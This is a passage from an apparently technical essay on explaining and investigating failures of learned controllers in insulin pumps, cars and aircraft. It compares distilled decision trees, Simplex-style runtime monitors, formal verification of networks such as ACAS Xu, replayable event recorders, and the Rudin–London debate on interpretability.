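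Large trees are not readable in the ordinary sense. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree had about 1,800 decision nodes at a depth of 15. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone can always trace the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. An investigator has an easier job than a certifier because the investigator needs only the path that one decision took, which is at most 15 comparisons in a tree of depth 15.

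The tree explains a failure only if the tree was controlling the system when it failed. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. An automated check found that the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the original network did not make. They added one node to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. A developer who had kept the network and used the original tree only to explain it would have wrongly predicted that the network could miss in this way.

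Developers often report the percentage of decisions on which a tree and its network agree. A pump makes 288 decisions a day, so 99% agreement still leaves about three disagreements daily, and the percentage doesn't show whether any of them are dangerous. A tree that doesn't control the product is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same tests as any other.

Trees also need named inputs. The Pong tree received the ball's position and speed, which software had extracted from the images. A pump already has such inputs, but in a car, another network usually has to turn the images into a list of objects. A tree that planned the Cruise car's path would have shown which wrong input it acted on, but not why the detector had lost the woman on the ground.

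### A monitor that can overrule the learned part

Runtime assurance limits what a learned controller can do without making it readable. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one controls the system. The idea is older than learned controllers. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design (*Certified Control*, 2021). In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the safe controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

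The standards organisation ASTM turned this approach into requirements, mainly for drones, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It specifies an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, all built to the level of rigour set by the safety assessment. The complex function they supervise can lack the usual development evidence. ASTM lists easier upgrades as a benefit, because a developer can change the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasons for the standard's revision. An applicant still needs the authority's agreement before relying on the standard.

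For a car, the monitor could be a single rule that brakes fully when

$$d \le vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle, $v$ the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car brakes 16 metres before the obstacle. An investigator can check this rule against the log in minutes. The rule gives no clue to why the learned controller had not braked by then.

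*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves a control architecture safe without using any internal information about either of its two controllers. In one case study, the architecture prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks flying them sometimes output unsafe commands. The proof would hold whatever the networks had learned, which makes the architecture attractive for approval but also means that its monitor explains nothing about the networks.

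A monitor reduces performance less than a small tree might, but someone has to design its switching rule for each product, and a cautious rule causes false alarms. Uber delayed its braking by a second because it feared them. The monitor also covers only the hazards its designers specified. A cap on insulin, for example, prevents an overdose but not an underdose. If the car's monitor measures distance with the same learned detector as the main controller, both can miss the same pedestrian.

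The record of interventions can still help to find a cause. If the pump's cap limited 40 doses in a month across all wearers, about seven of those would fall in the four hours after 5 p.m. by chance. Thirty in that period would suggest that the dinner-time rule was the cause, before anyone was hurt. This works only if the pump logs requested as well as delivered doses.

### Proving specific properties

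A developer can also prove that a network never behaves in specified ways. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or no turn. It is fully a learned controller only where the aircraft follows that advice automatically.

Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that an array of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 internal nodes and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft. Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not prove that the networks never give faulty advice.

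Each node outputs $\max(0,x)$, so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. With 300 nodes, a naive proof might have to check $2^{300}$ combinations of these two cases. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, which searches for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex splits a node into its two cases only when necessary, and in their tests it never nested more than 69 splits.

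They checked ten properties. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on four. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that the property was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Another failure was a real fault. A network disagreed with the original table on one input, and the plan was to retrain it.

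These networks are now easy to check. In the 2026 competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but only 38 of 60 on a set of image classifiers chosen to be difficult.

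One benchmark closely resembles the taxiing example. It joins a steering network to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about whether the steering stays within set limits. But a proof that it does covers only the images the second network can generate. If that network always placed the slab joint under the painted line, the proof would hold, but the aircraft would still leave the pavement at the older airport.

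Most of these questions concern a single output. Proofs about closed loops also need a model of the machine and its surroundings, and they are limited to smaller systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested its method on 12 problems, and the largest included an aircraft model with 12 state variables. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible, and recommends runtime monitors to cover what can't be verified.

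Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, a manufacturer should run two independent tools on any property its safety case depends on.

For the pump, a useful property would be that the same glucose readings never produce doses more than 10% apart at two different hours. Testing this means comparing two copies of the network, which the competition's new file format can express. If the property failed, the tool would return the exact readings and hours to replay. If it held, an investigator could rule out the clock as a cause of any later overdose, though someone would have had to suspect the clock to test for it.

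### A record complete enough for a replay

Roboticists have long wanted robots to carry something like a flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for such a recorder, which would store sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of internal states would show an investigator "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is realistic if programmers wrote the robot's ethical rules, because its internal states then have meanings. A neural network's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and recording it is useful mainly because a replay can start from it.

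The table estimates the size of the record of one event for a car with an end-to-end model. The estimate assumes a 30-second window, about twice as long as the one proposed for the new UNECE rules, to also cover mistakes that develop more slowly.

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 8 cameras, 20 two-megapixel frames a second, one byte per pixel | 9,600 MB |
| Model's internal state | 10 million two-byte numbers, saved once a second | 600 MB |
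| Laser scans | 1 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 480 MB |
| Speed, braking and other signals | 1,000 signals, 100 times a second, 8 bytes each | 24 MB |
| Model's outputs | 20 decisions a second, 10 kilobytes each | 6 MB |
| Random seeds | One 8-byte seed per decision | 0.005 MB |
| Versions of the model, software and hardware; sensor calibration | Saved once | Under 1 MB |
| **Total** | | **About 10.7 GB** |

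The manufacturer's archive of the weights adds 2 gigabytes per release for a model with a billion two-byte weights.

Storage for 10.7 gigabytes is cheap, but collecting the data is harder. A crash can happen at any time, so the recorder has to keep the latest 30 seconds by continuously overwriting older data, at about 360 megabytes a second. That would wear out ordinary flash memory. A designer could instead keep the 30 seconds in working memory and copy them to permanent storage after a collision, which takes 21 seconds at 500 megabytes a second. The recorder would then need its own power supply in case the crash cuts off the battery.

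The software and hardware versions are a small part of the record, but they can affect a replay. Ladner and colleagues found that the same network can give slightly different outputs in different software, because computers round numbers and different software may add them in different orders. They had to fix the exact software versions to get reproducible results. An investigator can compare the replay with the stored outputs to see whether such differences matter.

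This record doesn't prevent harm, and it contains images of people who never agreed to be filmed. Overwriting everything except the period around an event reduces the privacy problem. The record also can't capture what people intended. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot. Volunteer investigators used the recorder's data alongside interviews with the wearer and witnesses.

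### What the law should demand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. She writes that a separate explanation of a model can never be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. It also leaves engineers with two models to troubleshoot. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct its data and improve its predictions.

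The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in a 2019 paper about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while a convincing theory about how cancer recurs led surgeons to perform radical mastectomies that trials later showed were unnecessary. London would limit a system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and would keep auditing it in use. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues later made a similar case for validation.

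Rudin's best answer is that a trial can miss the dinner-time rule, while someone reading the tree could question it at once. London could reply that the reader wouldn't know whether the rule was a mistake. Giving more insulin for an evening rise may help most wearers on most days, and only outcome data can show whether it does more harm than good.

Some bioethicists argue that a less accurate model may lead to better care if doctors can understand it and use it well, though that argument hardly applies to a pump or car that acts by itself.

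Supporters of mandatory recorders point to failures that neither reading the controller nor running trials would catch. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) repeats an earlier proposal that all robots should carry a recorder. An obvious objection is that a record helps only after someone has been hurt. The supporters' best reply is that thousands of products may share the same network, so finding the cause of one failure can prevent many others. Some failures are also too rare for any affordable trial to reveal. Rudin could object that a recording of an unreadable controller is still unreadable, but a replay can test what the controller responds to if the investigators choose what to change.

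Rudin's and London's positions overlap for some learned controllers. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest where inputs have clear meanings, as in a pump controller, though the results for walking and running robots show that readability can still reduce performance elsewhere. London accepts that explanations are reasonable in fields such as structural engineering, where people understand the causes well. That covers calculating braking distances but not recognising a pedestrian in the rain. A law could therefore require developers to try a readable controller where the inputs are few and named, and to justify any other choice with test results.

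A replayable record is the better general requirement because it suits every design and does not make the controller less accurate. After a few years, regulators could also use the replays as evidence in the dispute, by counting how many failures a reader of the controller's rules would probably have noticed and how many a larger trial would have revealed.
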